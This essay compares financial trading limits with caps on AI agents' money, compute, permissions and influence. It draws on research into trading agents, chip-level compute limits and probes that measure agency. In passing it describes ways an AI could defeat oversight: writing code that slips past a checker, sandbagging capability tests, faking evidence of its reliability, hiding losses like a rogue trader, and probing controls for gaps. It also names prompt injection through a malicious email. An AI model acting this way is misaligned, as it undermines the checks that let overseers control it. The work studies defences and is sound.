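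*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI agents in finance, raises the related concern that a language model writing risk rules might produce different rules from the same policy on different attempts, in a part of the system that should be predictable. The Lean proposal reduces this problem by translating each policy before trading and storing the result, so a person who reads Lean can review it. Its first phase would also compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers without blocking any trades, which would be a useful test of the translation.

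As a further defence, the design runs its software in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment without access to the rest of the computer. According to the paper, this would contain the damage even if an attacker corrupted the translation. The sandbox would protect the firm's other systems, but it would not stop a harmful trade that the gate wrongly approves, because that trade would leave through the channel for approved trades.

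### What a proof of a limit leaves open

The proof of the invariant holds for any value of *L*, including one that is a thousand times too high. Choosing *L* still requires judging how much the firm can afford to lose.

False inputs are harder to guard against. A verified gate would have added up Jérôme Kerviel's fictitious trades at Société Générale correctly and reached the wrong total. But verification can help expose a missing check on the inputs. In 2022, Citigroup's software replaced a missing price with −1. In a gate that limits the value of purchases, an order at that price would lower the total and make room for more purchases. An attempt to prove that the gate enforces its limit would fail until the programmer assumed that prices are positive. The programmer would then know that the gate has to reject orders without a valid price.

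Khan distinguishes what is proved about the budget library from what is taken on trust. The compiler prevents the same budget from being spent twice. The library enforces the cap by subtraction while the program runs, which works only if it doesn't underestimate what a call to an AI model will cost. The default estimate sets aside four to six times the actual cost, much as a gate that counts every open order in full overstates exposure. The library also relies on the AI provider to report usage truthfully. For models that reason at length before answering, providers may bill for hidden text beyond the library's assumed maximum, so Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main cap for those models.

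Khan leaves open whether the compiled program keeps to the cap. A proof about source code doesn't automatically cover the machine code a compiler produces from it, or the copy installed on each server. Knight Capital could have proved its new router code correct in 2012 and still suffered its trading losses, because one of its eight servers was running the old code. A firm can reduce this risk by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved program and refusing orders from any server whose software doesn't match it.

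### Complete mediation

A verified gate also can't stop an order that bypasses it. Computer security researchers faced this problem in the early 1970s, when many users shared one machine and some files were secret. They developed the *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether a program may use a protected resource. It must check every request, which is called *complete mediation*. The programs it controls must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough to analyse thoroughly.

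Knight's checks lacked complete mediation because they came before the router that created the unwanted orders. FTX's liquidation software lacked it because the code exempted one customer. JPMorgan's VaR limit had a different weakness, because people who wanted to take more risk could influence the model that measured the risk.

One way to achieve complete mediation is to give only the gate something that every action needs. An exchange accepts orders only through an authorised connection, so a firm can keep the login details on the gate's computer and block all other routes from the trading program to the exchange. Staff can then check who has the login details and which computers can connect. They also have to check any emergency backup connection, because an order could bypass the gate through it.

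Because the monitor must be small, simple limits are preferable. A gate that counts shares needs a few numbers and one comparison, whereas a gate that limits value at risk (VaR) also needs prices, volatility estimates and a pricing model.

### Checking programs or checking actions

A firm might want to examine a trading program once and approve it if it can never break a rule, instead of checking every order. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no checking method can approve every safe program and no unsafe ones. The theorem applies to programs that are written in any general-purpose language and may run for an unlimited time.

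One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A trading program could check the even numbers in turn and send an enormous order if it found an exception. The program would be safe only if the conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not settled when Pérez-Acle wrote. Pérez-Acle ran a similar program for a million steps without a violation, but that doesn't establish what it will do later.

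The proof replaces the search for an exception with an arbitrary computation, so the program breaks the rule exactly when that computation finishes. A method that approved exactly the safe programs would therefore identify exactly the computations that never finish, and Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no method can do this. Violations are easier to establish, because anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it break the rule.

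A time limit makes the question answerable, but not always quickly. Someone can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. A checker that is always correct therefore needs about as long as running the program for the full time allowed.

Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe, and watching each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. The theorem therefore matters most when the program's author, who could be a capable AI system writing its own code, wants to get past the checker.

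A gate that checks orders avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. It compares each order with the limit, then accepts or rejects the order. The Goldbach program could run behind the gate for years, and if it ever sent its enormous order, the gate would reject it.

The invariant is also a claim that something will never happen, yet its proof takes only a few lines. The theorem allows this because it rules out a method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular one. The gate handles only a few kinds of events, and its proof holds whatever orders arrive, so nobody needs to verify the trading program as well.

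A firm that wants to approve programs in advance can choose to accept only those it can prove safe. Pérez-Acle gives the example of Linux, which checks small programs before running them in its kernel and rejects some harmless ones because it can't prove they are safe.

A gate can enforce a limit on shares or dollars because it can detect a forbidden order before the order takes effect. Some other rules can't be enforced this way. For example, a program's output reveals a secret if a different secret would have produced a different output, and a gate can't determine that from a single run. Comparing two runs with different secrets doesn't always settle the matter, because a run that has published less so far may have stopped for good or may only be slower.

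## Limits on AI agents that already trade

A gate that checks orders can handle an AI agent's orders like those of any other program, provided that they all pass through it. In 2026, US retail brokers began to let language models trade options on customers' accounts. Robinhood, which has about 27 million funded customers, opened the service to all its US customers in July. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured which limits such agents trade under.

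### Twenty-six options agents

Wang and Saxena ran six searches on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 765 projects. A keyword filter cut these to 468. They read those and kept 215 in which a language model plays a part in options decisions. Most of the 215 are probably experiments, because 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest and 161 had no "stars", the bookmarks that GitHub users give projects they like.

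They then scored 26 systems in detail. These were the eight broker interfaces for AI agents that they found, two academic systems, the seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen to cover a range of designs. For each of 18 safeguards, they recorded whether code or broker policy enforces it outside the model. A safeguard got only partial credit if it was optional, could be switched off by the agent, or depended on the model following an instruction.

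| Finding | Systems |
|---|---|
| Can place orders | 22 of 26 |
| Can trade with no mandatory human step | 17 of 26 |
| Can reach an unbounded loss | 13 of 26, including 6 of the 8 broker interfaces |
| Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | 10 of the 22 that can place orders |
| Compute and enforce a maximum loss before entry | 4 of the 22 that can place orders |

The figure of 10 out of 22 overstates how common such limits are, because six of the ten are among the less popular projects that Wang and Saxena picked for their designs. Only 4 of the 15 broker interfaces and popular projects enforce one. The definition also counts mandatory human approval as a limit. Two of the three broker interfaces that qualify, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, but neither documents a check on the maximum loss. Human approval can fail to stop a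 mistaken order, as it did in 2022, when Citigroup's trader clicked to approve erroneous orders.

Other features of the scoring may make the systems look worse than they are. Wang and Saxena scored public documentation and code, so an undocumented safeguard counted as missing. For example, US brokers must run pre-trade credit checks under Rule 15c3-5 even if their AI documentation doesn't mention them. The count of unbounded losses assumes the most permissive settings and an account with the broker's highest level of options approval, which many customers don't have. One person scored the systems, partly with a language model's help, and nobody else scored them independently.

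Some of the weaknesses have precedents in conventional trading. Webull's interface contains limits on order size and value, but the code that checks options orders never uses them, much as Knight never connected its $2 million limit to its router. The broker tastytrade requires a trial run before each order, but the same agent requests the confirmation and then uses it. The agent is therefore "policing itself", as the SEC said of customers who run their own checks. One of the most popular open-source projects, lumibot, addresses 17 of the 18 safeguards but enforces none of them outside the model.

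The two best-protected open-source projects each enforce eight safeguards, but one had no stars and the other had three. In one of them, ordinary code determines which trades are acceptable, and the language model can only reject those trades.

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expected "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working under human supervision. Wang and Saxena's results look quite different, but they searched public systems, not the private trading desks of banks and funds, where Gong's forecast may still be right.

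### The missing put

Suppose a share trades at $100. An agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, both on 100 shares and with the same expiry date. The agent receives $1 per share more for the first put than it pays for the second. Traders call this a *spread*, and each option in it a *leg*. Once the share price is below $95, the second put gains as much as the first loses with any further fall, so the agent's total loss stops growing.

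If the second put is missing, the loss keeps growing until the share price reaches zero:

| Share price at expiry | Both puts | Sold put only |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | Gain of $100 | Gain of $100 |
| $95 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $400 |
| $80 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $1,900 |
| $50 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $4,900 |
| $0 | Loss of $400 | Loss of $9,900 |

The table uses a $1 premium in both cases, as Wang and Saxena do. An agent that never bought the second put would keep a little more premium and lose slightly less.

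A limit of one contract per option allows both the spread and the unprotected put. A limit on gross notional treats the safer position as the larger one, counting the spread as $20,000 and the unprotected put as $10,000. Under a $20,000 limit, the agent could hold one spread with a maximum loss of $400 or two unprotected puts with a maximum loss of $19,800.

Selling calls without owning the shares is worse, because the seller may have to buy them at any price and the loss has no upper bound. In 2018 a fund run by people sold unprotected options on natural gas, and the price of gas rose 18%. The fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

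### Computing the largest loss

Wang and Saxena propose that brokers calculate the largest possible loss before accepting an agent's order, and reject the order if that loss is unbounded or above the account's cap. The calculation is simple for options on one share with the same expiry. If *S* is the share price at expiry, the spread's profit per share is

*P*(*S*) = 1 − max(100 − *S*, 0) + max(95 − *S*, 0).

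The graph of this profit is made of straight lines and can bend only at a strike, so the software needs to check only a price of zero, each strike, and whether the loss keeps growing above the highest strike. *P*(0) and *P*(95) are both −$4, and *P*(100) is $1, where the profit stays at all higher prices. The largest loss is therefore $4 per share, or $400. Unlike value at risk, this figure doesn't depend on an estimate of volatility.

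Wang and Saxena also want the broker to check each leg separately, because the sold put might fill before the protective one. But the sold put alone can lose $9,900, so a broker that applied a $1,000 cap to every leg would reject this spread. If the broker can guarantee that both legs trade together or not at all, it can check only the combination. Some brokers route the legs separately, which Wang and Saxena list as an unsolved problem.

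The gate must also calculate the maximum loss on everything the account would hold after the order. An agent could buy a complete spread and later sell the protective put. The sale only closes a position and brings in cash, but it raises the maximum loss from $400 to about $9,900.

Banning unprotected options ensures that customers can pay their losses, but it doesn't keep those losses small. Robinhood and the broker Alpaca both ban these options but let agents sell *cash-secured* puts, for which the customer sets aside enough money to buy the shares. Such a put on 100 shares, with a strike price of $100 and a premium of $1 per share, can still lose $9,900. A maximum-loss cap of $5,000 would block this trade, but it would also block it for many investors who would be happy to own the shares at that price.

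### Caps in prediction markets

In a *prediction market*, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. A buyer who pays 60 cents can lose at most 60 cents, so a cap on an agent's spending also caps its losses.

In *Prediction Arena* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US prediction market, for 57 days from 12 January. Software outside the models stopped each one from putting more than 15% of its account into a single market or spending money it didn't have. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its starting capital, and together they lost about $14,400.

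The limits apparently worked as designed, but a cap on each market doesn't prevent a long series of moderate losses, and seven bad bets at once could have emptied an account. On Polymarket, a second prediction market, the same models lost an average of only 1.1% over four weeks, so the Kalshi results depend partly on the market.

The models' instructions also included advice on managing risk, but *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models often ignored it and that only the limits written in code held. Wang and colleagues built Raven-Agent, a trading system in which a language model estimates probabilities and ordinary code applies the trading rules. The code caps the size of each trade, the total of all open positions, and the total held on any one event. It also sells a position that has lost too much, and opens no new ones once the account has fallen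 too far from its peak. Setting that last threshold at 10% would have stopped every model in Prediction Arena from opening new positions at some point, since each fell at least 16% from its peak.

Wang and colleagues tested Raven-Agent by replaying old forecasts under different trading rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Adding Raven-Agent's checks reduced the loss to 4.7%, and betting more on the more promising forecasts turned it into a gain of 15.9%. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing the size of each bet. The checks included caps but also rejected trades based on old prices or low confidence, so the test can't isolate the effect of the caps.

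The full system made only 42 trades in the replay. It also made 20 predictions with real money, which earned $53.92. In the replay, the system held positions until the event was decided, so the replay didn't test the rule for selling losing positions. That rule may not help much anyway, because news can move a contract from 60 cents to almost nothing before anyone can sell.

### Bounded action authority

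A similar idea for agents that deal with customers comes from Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*. Their *bounded action authority* resembles a manager's approval limit. An agent *s* may take an action *a* on its own only if

*v*(*a*) ≤ κ(*s*),

where *v*(*a*) is the value of the action, such as the amount of a refund, and κ(*s*) is the agent's ceiling. Larger actions go to a person. The ceiling should be lower for agents that act without supervision and for actions that are hard to reverse. It doesn't depend on how confident the agent is, because an agent can be confident and wrong.

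Splitting a large action into smaller ones would defeat this ceiling too, so Aldridge and Krawciw add a second one on the total value of actions over a rolling period. An agent that exceeds it must stop acting alone until someone has reviewed the case. Aldridge and Krawciw also want firms to add up the actions of different agents built on the same model, since one faulty update could affect them all.

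Aldridge and Krawciw haven't tested this control. Measuring *v*(*a*) may be the hardest part, because suspending a customer's account has no obvious price, and they suggest that each firm create its own scale of severity. Promises are another difficulty. Aldridge and Krawciw cite a tribunal ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. A ceiling on payments wouldn't have prevented that, because the chatbot's words alone created the liability.

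Two other designs would adjust an agent's limits as evidence of its reliability changes. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) would let an agent earn more authority through good performance, up to a ceiling that only the user can raise. The ceiling protects against an agent that fabricates evidence of its reliability. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* would lower an agent's maximum order value, or restrict it to recommending trades, when there is less reason to trust it. JPMorgan's managers did the opposite in 2012, when they raised limits as the evidence of risk grew.

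### Losses so far

Wang and Saxena found no public report of a loss by an autonomous options agent. This is weak evidence of safety, since most of the systems were only months old and private traders rarely publish their losses. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviewed research up to the end of August and found few audited records of AI systems trading with real money.

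Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) reports that a trading bot lost $250,000 by sending it to someone instead of a small tip. A limit on trades wouldn't have applied to this payment, but even a high cap on single payments would have stopped it.

### US supervision

In April 2026, US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of losses from faulty or misused models. The new guidance leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) calls "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software that doesn't rely on statistical or economic theory. So if a bank let an AI agent trade under a cap on the number of contracts, the guidance wouldn't cover the agent or the cap, but it would cover a value-at-risk model used alongside them.

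Banks are still responsible for controlling their agents. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* tells them to use their own risk management to choose controls for systems the guidance doesn't cover, and supervisors can still act against unsafe practices. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must work out the details themselves. The supervisors planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, and in July CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

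The guidance is for banks, whereas most of the brokers that Wang and Saxena examined answer to the SEC and FINRA. FINRA Rule 2360 requires a broker to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading, based on the customer's experience and finances. At several brokers, that approval also covers the customer's AI agent. An investor with 20 years' experience who is approved to sell uncovered calls could connect an agent written last week, and the agent could sell them too.

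Wang and Saxena suggest that brokers give each agent its own approval level that excludes unprotected options. By their count, this would remove the possibility of unbounded loss from six of the eight broker interfaces without any change to the agents. Brokers would also have to state the level clearly. According to Robinhood's support page, agents can only buy options, but according to the documentation for its order tool, they can also sell covered calls and cash-secured puts.

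## Which features would carry over to caps on compute, money, permissions and influence

A broker can check a trading agent's orders because they all take much the same form. Most AI agents do more varied work, such as writing software or answering customers, so it is less clear what a limit on them should count. Several writers have still looked to finance for ways to control them.

The essay *Useful Is Not Governable* uses the Knight accident to argue that companies should set limits on an agent before it acts, because people may not notice trouble in time. It sorts actions into those an agent may propose, those it may prepare, those it may carry out with approval, and those it may never take. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) makes a similar point. The bank, which lost billions on the London Whale's trades, wants controls on agents to work "at the point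 of execution", where Knight had none.

*Spotting and Avoiding ROT in Your Agentic AI* (McCallum, 2026) compares agents with rogue traders, who hide their losses and keep trading to win the money back. Nick Leeson did this at Barings Bank for three years, and his losses of £800 million bankrupted it. McCallum suggests that a person approve an agent's orders once it places more than ten an hour. Companies could also replace their agents from time to time, much as banks make traders take leave so that fraud comes to light. That would probably work less well for agents, because a replacement built on the same model may repeat the old agent's mistakes.

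In *Monsters in the deep* (2024), Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, applied the comparison only to AI traders. He argued that they need built-in loss limits and human oversight with a kill switch, and that their managers remain responsible for what they do.

### Six conditions

Financial limits work best under six conditions. The resource should come in countable units, and every use of it should pass through a check. Someone should be able to add up everything one party holds, which nobody did for Amaranth's positions across two exchanges. The party should not be able to alter the measure, whereas JPMorgan's traders could. Stopping the activity should leave things in a tolerable state. Whoever sets the limit should lose money if it is too high, which was not true of FTX when it lent out its customers' deposits.

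The table applies these conditions to four things an AI agent might use.

| Condition | Money | Metered compute | Permissions | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable unit | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Every use passes a check | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| One party to add up over | Mostly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Measure the agent can't shape | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Safe state after stopping | Partly | Mostly | Partly | No |
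| Limit-setter bears the loss | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Rarely |

Limits carry over well to **money** because a bank or card company checks each payment and keeps a record that the agent can't edit. The bank also knows who owns the account, so a company can add up its agents' spending if it knows about all their accounts. But a payment limit doesn't stop an agent from signing a contract for more than the limit, and switching the agent off doesn't cancel the contract. The company usually bears the loss, which gives it a reason to choose the limit carefully.

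**Compute** is measured in operations, processor-hours or tokens. An agent that runs on its operator's servers gets processor time only from the software that allocates it, which can stop providing more. A stopped computation does nothing further, although it may leave a job half done.

Some evidence suggests that such a cap restricts what an agent can achieve. The UK's AI Security Institute tested models on a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model completed it on a budget of less than 30 million tokens. Ye and Tan's example budget of 100,000 tokens is a 300th of that. But 300 agents with such budgets could use 30 million tokens between them, so the cap has to apply to their combined use. Better models may also need fewer tokens for the same attack.

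Adding up a developer's compute is harder than adding up an agent's. Some developers mostly rent processors from other companies, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates what each developer uses separately from what it owns. Epoch AI also found that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so a cap on them alone would probably have left most of it uncapped. Another weak point is that the operator pays the computing bill, but other people may suffer from what the agent does with the computation.

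A cap on **permissions** is easy to enforce if an agent needs a credential for each system it uses. Permissions are also easy to count, but the count means little because permission to read a public calendar counts the same as permission to empty the company's bank account.

A count becomes more useful if it covers only dangerous permissions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends the *Rule of Two*, under which an agent may have no more than two high-risk capabilities in one session. Meta's 2025 version lists three such capabilities: processing untrusted input, reaching sensitive data or systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under this rule, an agent that reads strangers' emails and can see customer records can't send anything out, so a malicious email can't trick it into leaking the records. The rule also needs aggregation, because one agent could copy a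 record into a shared file in one session and another agent could send the file in the next.

Permissions also tend to grow. Someone adds a tool or automates an approval because it saves time, and no single change looks reckless. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that firms widen an agent's limits to reduce the number of overrides and never tighten them again. Its example is Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled SEC charges for $90 million after a researcher changed live trading models without adequate oversight for nearly four years. That case is better evidence for controlling who can change a system than for gradual widening, but the remedy for both problems is to have someone outside the team approve changes and review them later.

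**Influence** over people or institutions fails almost every test. A company can count an agent's messages, but one message to a minister may matter more than a million advertisements. Software can check a message before it leaves, but the effect comes later, when people make decisions. Those people act in their own names, so nobody can trace the combined effect back to one agent. Surveys could ask people what influenced them, but the agent may have shaped their answers. Switching the agent off doesn't undo its effect on people who have already read its messages. Much of the harm may also fall on people who have no contract with the agent's owner. Caps on messages or recipients can restrict mass persuasion, but they do little to limit the effect of a single well-chosen message.

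### A compute limit in the chip

The proposal closest to a position limit would cap the computation used to train an AI model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor. All data and instructions would pass through this *guarantee processor*, so it could count the chip's operations and block the chip once the count reached a limit. The original idea came from David Dalrymple.

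Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations per model, and a developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they would reach the limit in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The guarantee processors would exchange signed messages to add up the operations in the whole run, even if the developer divided the chips among several data centres. They could then certify that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact figure.

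The count also has to follow the model. Otherwise the developer could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, move the model to other chips and continue with the count back at zero. Petrie and colleagues describe a rule that could prevent this, under which a model may leave a chip only in encrypted form and only other approved chips can decrypt it.

If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports and could also destroy the chip. The processors could also require a software update every three months or so and block any chip that missed one. That default is safer than the one at some brokers, where temporary increases stayed in force because nobody cancelled them.

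This design would meet several of the conditions unusually well, because it counts a physical quantity, all the work has to pass through it, and it adds up the total across sites. But it doesn't settle who sets the limit, which Petrie and colleagues say could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. If the owner could change the limit, it would resemble a trading limit set by the trader.

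Nobody has yet built a version that could resist a determined state, and the chips already in use lack these enclosures. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

A more basic problem is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of capability each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁶ when the limit was set. A limit on shares doesn't weaken this way, because 10,000 shares are the same stake in the company next year.

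Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worries that small, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter points out that the figure covers most of the year's models, and that the strongest may have used more. Even so, a cap at that level would not have restricted most of a leading developer's new models. Regulators could lower the cap as methods improve, but they would then have to monitor many more chips and would restrict more harmless work.

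### Limits on research and on results

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of a company's compute used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and the company uses 51% to serve customers. Each company would log every job's purpose, user, chip type and processor-hours.

The hours are easy to count, but a company could label a training run as safety monitoring. Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method robust against companies that want to cheat, but they estimate that further auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The auditors need to be independent of the company. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor figures such as its compute allocation.

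In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes measuring the result of training instead, using a shared measure of how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives each correct next token a probability *p*, its *loss* is the average of −log *p*, and its *perplexity* is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower loss, so a limit on capability would be a floor on loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, developers would each promise not to go below a floor until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

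Better training methods weaken a compute cap but not this limit, because they lower the loss too. However, loss covers only *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). A floor slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

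A loss limit would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Traders under a VaR limit do something similar when they move their risk into events that VaR leaves out.

Control over the measure is a problem here too. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI calculated its figures on text from its own code. Figures from different companies are hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently and learn from different data. An independent body could hold a shared test text if it kept the text out of every company's training data.

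The numerical limit would need frequent review. Cotra and Denain found that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A floor set 0.1 below the current level would have lasted four and a half years at the old rate, but would last less than eight months at the new one.

Another option is to limit a model's score on tests of its abilities. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their chips could stop training a model once it scored too high. But a developer could train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. Counting operations avoids this problem, because a chip performs the same number of operations whether or not the model is hiding its abilities.

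### A ceiling on agency

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* makes a more ambitious proposal, to cap how strongly a system behaves like an independent agent. It divides agency into three parts. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the system keeps the same preferences across tasks. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking a person. *Goal persistence* is how long it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

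The measurement would use *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a property from the numbers inside a model while it runs. Researchers would train a probe for each part of agency on examples of multi-step tasks. An operator would then choose a target between −1 and 1, and software would adjust the model's internal numbers *h* as it worked:

*h* ← *h* + α*v*,

where *v* is the direction associated with, say, persistence, and α is the size of the adjustment. The software would keep changing α until a second probe showed the target score. Regulators could set lower ceilings for sensitive uses and an absolute ceiling for all systems, and insurers could charge more for systems with higher scores.

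Reading a model's internal numbers has an advantage over reading its answers, because a deceptive model may be able to control its answers more easily. But nobody has tested the scheme or knows how much harm a system with a persistence score of 0.4 could do. The adjustment might also lower the score without making the system less persistent, as JPMorgan's new model lowered VaR without reducing the portfolio. Researchers could check for this by comparing the scores with the system's behaviour on tasks not used to build the probes.

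Aggregation is another difficulty. Suppose every agent in a company gives up easily and so has a low persistence score. An ordinary program could start a new agent whenever the last one gave up, so the combined system would pursue its goal indefinitely even though each agent stayed under the ceiling.

### One email that costs nothing

*Useful Is Not Governable* raises the objection that finance may be the wrong model because markets are unusually easy to measure. A trader can do only a few kinds of things, each with a price, while a general agent can do serious harm without spending any money.

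Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a conference and gives it a prepaid card with $1,000 on it, an email account and access to the company's files. If the agent buys the wrong train tickets, the card limits the loss to $1,000. But if the agent mistakenly emails a hotel the records of 50,000 customers, and the leak costs the company $20 per customer, the company loses $1 million. The card doesn't limit that loss, because sending the email costs nothing.

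In general, let *c*(*a*) be the cost of an action *a* and *h*(*a*) the harm it does. With a budget of *B*, the worst single action does harm of

max *h*(*a*) over all actions with *c*(*a*) ≤ *B*.

For someone who buys prediction-market contracts, the harm is never more than the price, so the worst case is at most *B*. The email costs nothing but does $1 million of harm, so the worst case is at least $1 million even if *B* is zero.

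The formula also shows why a cap may limit losses from error better than losses from deliberate harm. An agent that makes random mistakes will rarely choose the most harmful action within its budget, so a budget that rules out large purchases may prevent much of the expected loss. But an agent that intends harm will look for the most harmful action the budget still allows.

The remedy here is to limit the agent's permissions. It reads emails from strangers, can see customer records and can send messages, so it breaks the Rule of Two. It doesn't need customer records to book a hotel, and without access to them it couldn't have leaked them. The company could also let the agent write only to approved addresses, or have a person approve each email. Citigroup's unread warnings suggest that approval is the weakest of these options if the agent writes hundreds of emails a day.

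*Useful Is Not Governable* answers an objection it raises by saying that finance provides questions to ask about an AI system, not a template to copy. This advice is sensible, but it concedes a good deal to the objection. Asking who owns a limit is useful for any resource, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring influence or slow harms such as biased hiring.

### Agents without careers

Finance's best controls don't depend on deterrence, so they could work on AI agents even though an agent, unlike a trader, can't lose a job or go to prison for breaking a limit. Those penalties didn't stop Leeson or Kerviel. A pre-trade check rejects an order that is too large whether the sender made a mistake, wanted a bonus or had no motive at all.

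The threat of punishment can still affect the people who deploy the agent. Hall would hold trading managers responsible if their AI traders break the rules. A lawyer quoted by GARP, an association of risk managers, says that the law on principals and agents doesn't fit AI agents neatly, and that companies may be liable for an agent's conduct even if they didn't foresee it. Such liability would give companies a reason to set lower limits, but damages beyond what they could afford to pay would give them no further reason.

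A capable agent may also search for gaps more thoroughly than any trader. McCallum observes that in every rogue-trading scandal, a motivated trader had found loopholes in the bank's controls. An agent could try thousands of routes without tiring. Hall adds that an AI system will pursue whatever measure its training rewards, even if that measure poorly reflects what people want. Hall therefore wants tests of whether an AI trader values compliance itself or merely avoids getting caught.

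This is the most serious objection, because most of the evidence that simple limits work comes from faulty programs and from people with limited time. It applies most to limits that rely on a model of risk, since theorems about VaR and expected shortfall show that a good optimiser can satisfy such a limit and still take the risk. It applies less to a bank's payment limit, because more searching doesn't help an agent if the bank checks every payment correctly and the agent has no other way to pay. Even if a proof rules out errors in the bank's check, the agent could still use a stolen password to pay from another account.

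Companies can prepare for such gaps by using several limits. An agent that searches for gaps will look for an action that every check misses, so the checks need to work differently and be controlled by different people. A bank could enforce the $1,000 budget, the company's mail server the list of approved addresses, and the computing provider a token limit. An agent that got around one limit would still face the others, unless a single administrator's password could change all three.
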